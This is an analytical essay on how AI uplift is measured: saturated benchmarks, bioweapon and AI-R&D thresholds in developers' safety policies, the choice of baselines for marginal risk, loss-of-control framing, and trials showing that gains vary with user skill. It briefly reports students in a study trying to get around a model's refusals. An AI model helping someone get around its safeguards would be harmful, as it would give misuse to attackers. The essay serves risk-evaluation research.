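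A quick test is also of little use once it has become too easy. By mid-2025 most public benchmarks for biological risk were close to that point, with the Virology Capabilities Test as the main exception. The problem has since spread to other areas. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, partly because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability. A developer can still rerun such a test in a day, but near-perfect scores don't show how much better each new model is than the last. Trials can also become too easy, although longer or harder projects leave more room for improvement.

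### Thresholds set at a level

Some safety rules take effect at a fixed level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company built the policy on if-then commitments of this sort, which require stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level. One attraction of such a rule is that people can agree on it before anyone knows which company will reach that level first or what its competitors will be selling by then.

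Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses a similar idea. It defines absolute risk as the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's, which is slightly different from the total risk that Anthropic's own models create. In the earlier example of three companies with interchangeable models, each could truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would change nothing. That claim is no excuse under Anthropic's definition, because the calculation already assumes that every other developer behaves the same way.

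A level of performance is harder to define for people who use a model than for a model alone, and in 2026 Anthropic changed its approach to this for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows the old and new thresholds side by side, and their main terms differ as follows.

| | Before 26 May 2026 | From 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps threat actors | Functionally substitutes for scarce human expertise |
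| Who uses it | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team |
| What they achieve | They create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | They complete the whole process, from design to deployment |
| Potential harm | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19 |

A model crosses the new threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. A footnote gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading programmes.

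A model can meet one kind of threshold without meeting the other. Suppose a team has a 2% chance of completing a difficult project alone, a 20% chance with a model, and a 30% chance with a world-leading specialist. The model makes success ten times as likely as it is for the team alone, so most people would say it meets the "significantly help" threshold. But it does not meet the "functionally substitute" threshold, because the team would still be more likely to succeed with the specialist than with the model.

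So the new threshold is closer to absolute performance but isn't purely absolute. The word "otherwise" refers to a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, so Anthropic has kept a baseline. And the team using the model has to reach the specialist's level, not the model by itself.

Anthropic (2026) says in its log of changes that it made the revision to better track "the threat model of concern". In the system card, the company calls the change a clarification of what it had always meant, and adds that its earlier arguments that particular models had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one.

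The revision is defensible. "Significantly" is vague, and almost any competent model significantly helps a researcher with something. If the shortage of elite specialists really is the main barrier to such weapons, a threshold based on whether a model can replace those specialists measures the right capability.

Mowshowitz regards the new threshold as strictly harder to cross, so he thinks Anthropic weakened its policy and should not have called the change a clarification. He also doubts that elite expertise is the only barrier that matters, since a well-funded state might succeed with a group of second-tier specialists, and its team might need the model's help with only part of the work. Later, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he called substitution a reasonable main scenario but worried about Anthropic considering only that one.

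Mowshowitz is right that the new threshold is harder to cross in the way that matters most. A model that makes a team much more likely to succeed, but still falls short of a world-leading specialist, could have crossed the old threshold and would not cross the new one. The new threshold is not quite "strictly harder", though, because a model could cross it more easily on two counts. The minimum harm has dropped from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it, and the example team has more money.

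This seems to have made a practical difference within months. In its February report, Anthropic judged that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced actors trying to produce novel weapons. By August the company had stronger models, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), its next report concluded that they may provide significant uplift to the relevant actors but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic probably could not have confidently cleared a model that may provide "significant uplift" under the old wording about significant help, except perhaps by arguing that the resulting harm would not go far enough beyond COVID-19. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that a model's failure to reach the new threshold does not show whether it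 had reached the old one. Anthropic could settle that by reporting its judgement against both.

The substitution threshold leaves out help for people who already have the expertise. A team that employs a world-leading specialist doesn't need a substitute, but AI may still help it finish sooner. Anthropic acknowledges that it is uncertain how much Opus 4.8 might speed up weapons development by people with this expertise.

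It is also difficult to test. A direct trial would give some teams the model and others one of a few hundred specialists, and have them work on a project that nobody should carry out. Anthropic instead relies on expert judgement and narrower tests. It decided that Mythos Preview fell short because of weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad. These abilities are plausible things to look for in a specialist, but this kind of judgement gives no estimate of how often a team would succeed with the model or with the specialist.

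### Replacing a company's own researchers

Anthropic has a second threshold based on substitution, for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The threshold also covers cases where Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at twice the previous rate and it is plausible that automation is largely responsible.

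In July 2026 Anthropic decided that, under the second route, AI tools would not cross the threshold merely by keeping progress from slowing. Suppose capabilities have been advancing by 10 units a year, and other sources of progress then shrink. Without AI tools the rate would fall to 4, but the tools keep it at 10. This is a large uplift, because progress is two and a half times as fast as it would have been, but the observed rate has not changed. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may well continue.

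The absolute measure is probably better for that purpose, but a company that relies on it alone could be surprised by a sudden acceleration. If whatever was slowing progress went away, the contribution of the AI tools would show up as faster progress, which a company that had been tracking uplift would have expected.

The substitution route raises the question of how close current models are to doing an employee's job. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its researchers and engineers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

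The scores also show how large a difference a benchmark can miss. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks, so a company choosing between them by index score would have thought the choice made no difference. On Epoch's own tasks, Astra averaged 65% of the standard, 17 points below Fable. Those tasks are a narrow sample from one organisation, and the gap might close or reverse at another employer.

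Despite Epoch's results, the models could still be useful to its staff. A draft that reaches 82% of the required standard could save a researcher days, even if it isn't good enough to publish. A model can therefore fail completely as a substitute and still provide a large uplift, the reverse of the imagined trial with the stubborn users. The models also tended to rely on their first attempts, and they favored their own output over better work by people. An agent that does this needs somebody to check its work, so the user's skill still matters for this kind of research.

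## Which baseline: no AI, a fixed past year, or the AI already available

The same AI system and the same participants can produce an uplift of 35 percentage points, an uplift of 15 or a loss of 5, depending on what researchers let the control group use. Suppose that people with a new model and internet search succeed at a task 40% of the time. The table shows what a trial would find under four control conditions, using invented figures.

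| The control group has | Its success rate | Measured uplift | What the trial estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 5% | +35 points | What AI and search together add to people's own knowledge |
| Internet search | 20% | +20 points | What the new model adds for people who can already search |
| Internet search and an older model | 25% | +15 points | What the new model adds for people who already use AI |
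| Internet search and a human expert | 45% | −5 points | Whether the new model can replace an adviser |

The no-tools condition produces the largest uplift, but 15 of its 35 points come from search. This condition makes more sense when the AI group has no search either, as in a remote clinic with a model stored on an offline laptop.

An expert is a much harder baseline to beat. Despite the loss of 5 points, the model can still be useful to most people, who have no expert to ask, but the loss would matter to a hospital considering replacing a specialist advice line with a chatbot. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which a model crosses by substituting for a scarce specialist, also implies a comparison with an expert.

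The older model is the right comparison for a developer who wants to know what one more release will add. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts that this comparison could be valuable for a single release, but objects to basing a policy on it.

A trial can have more than one control group, but splitting the same number of people into more groups makes each comparison less precise. If researchers divide 120 people into three groups of 40 instead of two groups of 60, the standard error of each comparison (the typical size of its chance error) rises by about 22%. That loss of precision seems acceptable, because the trial can then measure both what AI adds to search and what the new model adds to the old one.

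### When the control group gets AI anyway

Contamination occurs when people in the control group get the treatment. Let d be the gain from using the AI, u the share of the AI group who use it, and c the share of the control group who use it secretly. If everyone who uses the AI gains the same amount, the trial will measure a gain of d × (u − c).

If the true gain is 20 points, everyone in the AI group uses the model, and 30% of the control group uses it covertly, measured uplift is 14 points. If a fifth of the AI group also never opens the model, measured uplift falls to 10. A researcher who knew both shares could recover the true gain by dividing 10 by 0.5, the difference between the two groups' rates of use (80% and 30%). But people who break the rules have little reason to admit it. And if some people gain more than others, the corrected figure applies only to those whose use of AI the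 trial changed.

AI answers in search engines have a similar effect, even when participants follow the rules. In the example above, 20% of people succeeded with search alone and 40% with the new model. If AI summaries in the search results provide a quarter of the model's benefit, the control group reaches 25% and uplift falls to 15 points. If better summaries provide half the benefit a year later, uplift falls to 10 points. Someone comparing the two trials might conclude that the model had become less dangerous, even though 40% of people succeeded with it both times.

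A control condition called "internet search" therefore changes over time. In RAND's 2023 trial, it was close to working without chatbots. In a trial today, it may be closer to the older-model row of the table, unless the researchers turn off the AI features. The two results can't be compared as if they had the same baseline.

Researchers can block AI services, as Active Site did in its laboratory trial, though this is much harder when participants work at home. Blocking also doesn't restore the web of a few years ago, because people have since used AI to write many of the pages a search engine finds. Even recruiting a control group is difficult where AI has become part of ordinary work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had to rethink its second trial of software developers because it was losing the developers and tasks that AI might speed up most.

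### The years that companies chose

Safety policies also need a reference baseline, and companies have made quite different choices.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 uses two past years as baselines. For biological and chemical weapons, the "High" threshold compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. For AI that speeds up AI research, a model reaches "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". One way to reach the next threshold, "Critical", is to produce a jump between generations of models, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

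Both baselines are fixed, but only the first is pre-AI. OpenAI's researchers already had chatbots in 2024, so a comparison with that year leaves out whatever help they were already getting. The 2024 baseline is sensible if the worry is a sudden acceleration, but it would understate AI's total contribution to their work.

OpenAI has kept the 2021 baseline since. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules, repeats the baseline for novices. OpenAI also still uses the older framework. In August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities under that framework for its upcoming model Astra.

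The two lowest tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk in the later document use different baselines. The lowest tier covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines, without specifying a year. The second covers models that give novices meaningful help relative to the tools of 2021. As search engines incorporate AI, a model could fit both tiers by adding little to present-day search but a great deal to the search of 2021. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by using the same year in both tiers.

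For loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, OpenAI describes levels of ability without a baseline year. Murray and colleagues likewise note that such scenarios have no baseline in the usual sense. The risk of losing control of AI is zero without AI, so the added risk equals the total risk.

Anthropic chose 2023 as the fixed baseline for its initial assessment of a model, before accounting for safeguards. That is only partly a pre-AI baseline, because GPT-4 was already available. Using 2023 instead of 2021 may make little difference for planning a biological attack, since RAND found no clear advantage from the models of summer 2023. It could matter more for programming, where people were already using AI tools.

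Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published policies in February 2025 with baselines that can move. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from GovAI, collected the wording:

- Microsoft considers a model's added capability "over and above currently available tools and information", and specifically includes available open-weight models.
- Amazon looks for material uplift beyond what people can already get from published research or from tools such as internet search. Williams and colleagues point out that these tools might include other companies' models, but Amazon doesn't say.
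- Meta's critical threshold applies only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

Meta's wording is the hardest to satisfy. If two companies release equally dangerous models, either model could enable the scenario without the other, so on a literal reading neither would meet the threshold. Microsoft's wording has a similar effect once one of the models is public, but the first one released would still show the full increase.

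The same phrase can refer to different baselines. OpenAI tracks only "net new" risks, which it defines as outcomes that people cannot achieve without frontier AI, using only existing tools such as those available in 2021. It credits Meta's framework as a partial inspiration for its criteria. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body that includes both companies, says that Meta counts other frontier models among the existing tools. A harm that people could already cause with a rival's frontier model could therefore be net new under OpenAI's criteria but not under Meta's.

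### Ten releases of three points each

Suppose 5% of people succeed at a dangerous task without AI. Ten models are then released in succession, each raising the success rate by 3 percentage points, so 35% succeed with the tenth. The tenth model's uplift is 3 points when measured against the ninth model, but 30 points when measured against no AI.

| Release | Success rate with it | Uplift over its predecessor | Uplift over the fixed baseline |
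|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Fourth | 17% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Seventh | 26% | 3 points | 21 points |
| Tenth | 35% | 3 points | 30 points |

If a policy required strict safeguards at an uplift of 10 points, the fourth model would trigger them under the fixed baseline, but no model would trigger them under the moving baseline.

The main case for a pre-AI baseline is that, with a post-AI baseline, each model may look safe while the accumulated risk becomes unacceptable. Alaga and Chen (2025) give this warning in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. Ziosi and colleagues share the worry, comparing the process to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. Alaga and Chen also reviewed developers' policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applied.

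The small size of real trials makes the problem worse. At the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 3,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 32% to 35%, but fewer than 30 per group to detect the rise from 5% to 35%. The median study that Paskov and colleagues examined had 110 people in total. A developer who ran a trial of that size after every release would probably report, accurately, no statistically significant uplift nearly every time.

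Adding up the ten results would not solve the developer's problem either, because their errors accumulate. The total would have a standard error of about 24 points, compared with about 7 for a single trial of the same size comparing the tenth model with no AI. A no-AI baseline therefore makes the total gain easier to measure as well as easier to see, provided that researchers can still find a control group that works without AI.

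One argument for a post-AI baseline is that it measures what a decision to withhold a model can change. If the first nine models are already public and people can keep using them, withholding the tenth prevents 3 successes in every hundred attempts, not the 30 implied by a fixed baseline. A fixed baseline would also show high uplift for much weaker models. If another company released a copy of the fifth model, which gives a 20% success rate, it would register 15 points of uplift. That is more than enough to trigger the safeguards in the example, although anyone could already do better with the tenth model. Eventually nearly every new model would exceed the threshold, which would no longer distinguish dangerous releases from redundant ones.

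The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment became cheaper and the success rate without AI rose from 5% to 15%, using the old 5% as the baseline would overstate AI's effect by 10 percentage points.

These arguments matter most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw one after releasing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes basing precautions on how a release compares with the best closed models. Releases that surpass those models would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring.

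When an open model is compared with the closed models already available, the baseline should be what people can actually get from the closed models. Suppose a closed model would give attackers a 40% success rate without its safeguards but only 10% with them. An equally capable open model, whose safeguards users can remove, would raise the rate attackers can achieve from 10% to 40%. An evaluator who compared only benchmark scores would miss this increase, because the two models have the same underlying capability.

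Who released the earlier models also matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observed that the baseline might include a company's own existing models or only those of its competitors. If a company runs its earlier models only on its own servers, it can withdraw them, so it has little excuse for treating them as a fixed part of the baseline. If it published their weights, it can no longer withdraw them, but the company itself raised the baseline that makes its next model look harmless.

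A reasonable rule is to include in the baseline any AI that would still be available if the model were not released, and to also report the change since a fixed year. Uplift over that baseline is relevant to whether to release the model, while the change since a fixed year is relevant to whether governments or the industry need to address the combined risk from all models. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The second recommendation is much more demanding, since no single developer controls the aggregate risk.

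### Lowering safeguards to match a competitor

Some companies use a fixed year as the baseline for deciding whether a model is dangerous, but consider the AI already available when choosing safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. Under these policies, a model still counts as dangerous after a competitor releases a similar one, but the company may change its safeguards.

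OpenAI allows itself this exception only if it rigorously confirms what the competitor has done, judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the adjustment, and remains more protective than the competitor. Williams and colleagues agree that the reasoning is intuitively appealing, since costly safeguards on one model may do little good if attackers can use another. But they argue that, for misuse, matching a competitor leaves total risk unchanged only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

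Attackers may not meet the first condition because they use the best-known model rather than the most dangerous one. If a famous company lowers its safeguards to match an obscure rival, it helps people who would never have found the rival. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but an open model can require hardware and technical skill that a chatbot on a website does not.

Williams and colleagues think the condition about using models together is unlikely to hold. Suppose, for example, that a task has two independent steps, and people have a 20% chance of completing each one alone. Model A raises the chance on the first step to 80%, and model B does the same for the second. The chance of completing both steps is 4% with no model, 16% with either model, and 64% with both. B adds 12 percentage points for people with no other model but 48 for people who already have A. A post-AI baseline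 can therefore show more uplift than a pre-AI one, and a company that assumes the opposite will underestimate the effect of its release.

Other kinds of harm grow with the number of users. If a chatbot's medical advice seriously harms one user in 100,000, a company with 10 million users that lowers its safeguards enough to match that rate will seriously harm about 100 people, however many its competitor has already harmed. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each carry a 1% chance of causing it. The combined chance is nearly 2%, and it could be higher if the models interact.

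A company would also have trouble judging a competitor's capabilities, its safeguards, and the effect on total risk. Developers already find it hard to judge the capabilities of their own models, and competitors may keep some safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure also has a motive to conclude that its rival is careless. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, which makes the task easier, so the argument for matching is most credible for these models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to permit comparisons with open models when a company decides how securely to guard its own weights. According to Williams and colleagues, it is less clear whether companies may make such comparisons for other safeguards.

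Even accurate judgements could let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its competitor would slow the decline in safeguards, but if the competitor weakened its safeguards again, OpenAI could weaken its own further and still keep the promise.

A dispute on the forum LessWrong shows how small each company's share of a risk can look. The post *marginal risk is bs* objects that the concept of marginal risk justifies unacceptable risks. It reasons that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should naively be a third to a tenth of the total. A commenter replied that it could be far less. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI, and whoever does so first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The chance of catastrophe is 72% with one developer,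 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. Each developer can therefore say that it adds less than 3 points to the risk created by the other two. The commenter meant this as a correction to the post, but if anything it strengthens the post's objection, because the three marginal risks add up to less than 9 points and leave about 80 points of the total attributed to no one.

### Comparing a company with its own past

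For some questions, no control group is available. An AI company is unlikely to make half its researchers work without AI for a year, so measuring how much AI speeds up its research requires comparing the company with its own past.

METR assessed how much AI R&D had sped up at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal test scores, data on computing power and about 15 interviews with staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

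AI is only one possible cause of this change in pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stresses that this share is very uncertain. If the earlier pace was 10 units a year and the present pace is 20, an 80% share means AI accounts for 8 of the extra 10 units. Progress without AI would then be 12 units a year, so AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.7 instead of 2.

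AI was also in use during the earlier period. If it had already contributed 1 of the original 10 units, progress without it would now be 11, and AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.8. METR's reference baseline doesn't show that earlier contribution, much as a 2024 baseline doesn't in OpenAI's framework.

The choice of years matters here because Anthropic's threshold is twice the previous rate. METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical pace was 20% faster, the index has accelerated by a factor of 1.6, not 1.9. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already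 crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The choice of models to compare also matters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and that its rate otherwise did not change. Adding recent internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and makes that argument much harder to defend. But outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

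Other comparisons with the past give larger numbers. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, which is a strong assumption for code written by AI. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. His baseline also includes years before chatbots, while METR's starts in 2024. And a researcher's output can double without doubling the company's progress if experiments have to wait for computers.

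Some Anthropic employees gave even higher estimates in informal polls, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them. The employees also had to imagine working without AI, which must get harder the longer they use it.

### When people get worse without AI

Uplift can also grow without anyone doing better, if people get worse at working without AI. Suppose accountants score 50 on a task without AI and 60 with it. Three years later they still score 60 with AI, but only 40 without it because they have stopped practising. A well-run trial would find that uplift had doubled from 10 points to 20. Reporting only the uplift would make this look like progress in AI.

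Randomised trials, including one with 1,222 participants, have found that using AI can lower people's later performance without it. This matters most if the loss lasts. People who do badly just after losing access to AI may have forgotten something, or they may be less willing to struggle with a problem they know a chatbot could solve. In the second case, a few weeks of working without AI might restore their old scores.

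The two uplift figures for the accountants serve different purposes. An employer who expects the AI service to fail for a day should use the 20 points, because that is what the firm would lose. An economist who wants to know what AI has added since it arrived should compare 60 with the original 50. A control group recruited today can't supply that 50, because its members have used AI for three years. It has to come from a test given to them, or to people like them, before they started using AI.

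Lost skill lowers the control group's scores and inflates the measured uplift, whereas contamination, the group's covert use of AI, raises those scores and shrinks the uplift. In a profession where nearly everyone uses AI, both may happen in the same trial, and readers can't tell from the uplift figure alone how far they cancel. Reporting both groups' absolute scores helps, because a fall in the control group's score between trials with the same tasks and similar participants would be a warning of lost skill. Lost skill is probably a smaller problem in biosecurity trials with novices, who have little laboratory skill to lose.

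## Who the users are: novices, experts and skill with AI

The same AI system can help one person a great deal and slow another down, so the uplift a trial measures depends on who takes part. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for four kinds of people doing the same task with the same model.

| User | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, new to AI | 20 | 25 | +5 |
| Novice, practised with AI | 20 | 50 | +30 |
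| Expert, new to AI | 85 | 80 | −5 |
| Expert, practised with AI | 85 | 95 | +10 |

The measured uplift would be 10 points in a trial with equal numbers of all four groups, 17.5 in one with only novices, and 2.5 in one with only experts. Each figure would be correct for that trial's participants but misleading if applied to almost anyone else.

Novices have more room to improve than experts. An expert who already scores 85 out of 100 without AI can gain at most 15 points, however good the model is. But experts usually know what to ask and can notice when an answer is wrong, while novices may not. On a task so hard that experts score only 30 without AI, experts also have plenty of room to improve and may gain more than novices.

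Subject expertise, skill with AI and motivation can vary separately. A virologist may never have used a chatbot, and a student who uses one every day may not care how the experiment turns out. In trials that compare "novices" with "experts", the two groups often differ in all three.

### Whether weaker or stronger performers gain more

In OpenAI's GPT-4 study, from January 2024, experts appeared to gain more from the model than students did, but neither group's gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it ran. The study recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants answered five written tasks about biological threats, and the expert graders did not know who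 had used the model. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the average score was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students.

However, the experts used a research version of the model that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version, which sometimes refused. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1% of the experts'. OpenAI also noticed students spending a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. The 0.63-point gap between the two groups' gains therefore reflects both the users' expertise and how readily the model answered, and nobody can separate the two effects using these data.

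The gap between two groups' gains is also harder to estimate precisely than either gain. When the groups are the same size and equally variable, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 times that of either gain. A study too small to establish either gain is therefore unlikely to show that one is larger than the other.

The marking may also have favoured experts. Participants who missed a preliminary step got no points for the more advanced steps that depended on it, so GPT-4's help with an advanced step didn't raise a student's score if the student had missed a preliminary one it depended on. Even so, on two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it.

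*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a larger trial that suggests the opposite. It involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. About half of the consultants did 18 tasks on designing and marketing a new shoe, which the researchers had picked as work that GPT-4 could do well. Consultants without AI averaged 4.38 out of 10 for quality, and those with GPT-4 averaged 5.68. Everyone had first done a similar task without AI. Among the AI users, the half who did worse on that first task improved more than the half who did better, although both improved.

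This finding is less reliable than it looks because it compares the AI users' second scores with their own first scores and leaves out the control group. Some people land in the weaker half through bad luck and tend to do better the next time, with or without AI.

Suppose the weaker half averages 3.5 on the first task and the stronger half 5.5. Without AI, their luck would even out on the second task and they would average 4 and 5. If AI then adds 1.3 points to everyone's score, they average 5.3 and 6.3. The weaker half has improved by 1.8 points and the stronger half by 0.8, even though AI helped both equally.

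Something like this probably happened at BCG. After adjusting for who had AI and for personal background, consultants who scored a point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the shoe tasks. At that rate, most of the original gap between the halves would disappear. The estimate includes the AI users, so AI may have caused some of the levelling. Comparing each half with control-group consultants from the same half would show how much AI contributed.

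Stronger pupils gained most in a school trial with a control group. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classes used a tutoring mode of Gemini in about half of their mathematics lessons. Their test scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than the other classes' (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). The gain was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation a pupil started above average. A pupil who started one standard deviation above average would therefore gain about 0.45, and one who started one below would gain about 0.06.

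Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation, weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers held the weaker pupils back. They could not check this against the conversations with Gemini, because pupils worked in pairs on shared devices. Teachers planned and led the lessons, so the trial estimates the effect of a whole way of teaching with Gemini, which may differ a lot from the effect of just giving pupils a chatbot.

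The studies also measured different outcomes. OpenAI and BCG measured how well people performed while they had the AI, whereas the tests in Sierra Leone measured what pupils had learned from using it. Results about performance are weak evidence about learning, and vice versa. A pupil who copies every answer from a chatbot may get full marks for homework and learn nothing. Gemini's tutoring mode limits such copying, as only 2.1% of its messages gave a direct solution. Someone planning an attack with a model at hand needs to perform well with it, and learning matters mainly if they might lose access to it.

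"Weak" and "strong" also mean different things across these trials. BCG admits about 1% of applicants, so even its weaker consultants could probably tell a good press release from a bad one. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* cites a study of small-business owners in Kenya in which stronger performers benefited from AI advice and weaker ones did worse when they followed it. One possible explanation for all these results is that people need some minimum of skill to use the help, and that above this minimum the less skilled gain more. Testing this would require a single trial with one model, one task and people of widely varying skill.

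AI may also close the gap between novices and experts on one part of a job and leave it open on another. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers who used AI on tasks outside their own field. They all brainstormed equally well, but people from distant fields did 13% worse than specialists at carrying out the work. That gap is between people who all had AI, so it doesn't show which of them gained more from it.

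### Skill with AI, and motivation

OpenAI's study found no effect of earlier language model use on accuracy, though the subgroups were too small to rule one out. About half of the students used language models every day, but very few of the experts did. OpenAI had also trained everyone in how to question a model and what mistakes to expect, which may have reduced any effect of earlier use.

In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, those who used AI more, or had used it for longer, thought it added more value to their work. Practice may have made them better at using it, but people who get a lot out of AI also have more reason to keep using it. A survey at a single point in time can't distinguish these explanations.

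Randomly training some users can show whether skill with AI affects uplift. At BCG, a third group of consultants had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well. Among the half of the consultants who did the shoe tasks, the training raised average quality from 5.68 to 5.86. The other half had to recommend one of a company's brands, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes that changed the answer. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would mislead people unless they guided it.

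| Brand assignment | Correct answer | Average time | Persuasiveness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Consultants with training were wrong most often, finished soonest and wrote the most convincing recommendations. The difference in correctness between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the study included only one assignment of this kind. Still, the results suggest that getting good material out of a model and knowing when to distrust it are separate skills, and that training in the first may weaken the second.

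Researchers also have to decide whose skill they want to represent. One solution Paskov and colleagues heard in interviews is to bring participants to a similar level of AI literacy. Training everyone makes a trial more consistent and better shows what a practised user could do, but it also makes the result less typical of the public. As people get used to AI, a trial from two years ago may understate what today's users would gain from the same model.

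Motivation is harder to observe. BCG tied the experiment to staff appraisals. The bottom 5% of performers lost a form of recognition that affects bonuses, and supervisors heard about the top 20%. Few biosecurity trials could offer comparable incentives. More motivation may not increase uplift, because it also helps people without AI. A determined person with only a search engine may read papers for weeks and do nearly as well as one with a chatbot. On a task where reading isn't enough, a determined person with a chatbot might put that effort into checking and improving the model's answers, which would increase uplift.

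### Experienced developers who were slower with AI

The best-known case of AI making experts worse comes from software. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their large projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Because METR randomised tasks instead of people, it could compare each developer's work with and without AI.

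Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. These errors are a good reason to distrust uplift figures based on asking people how much AI helps them.

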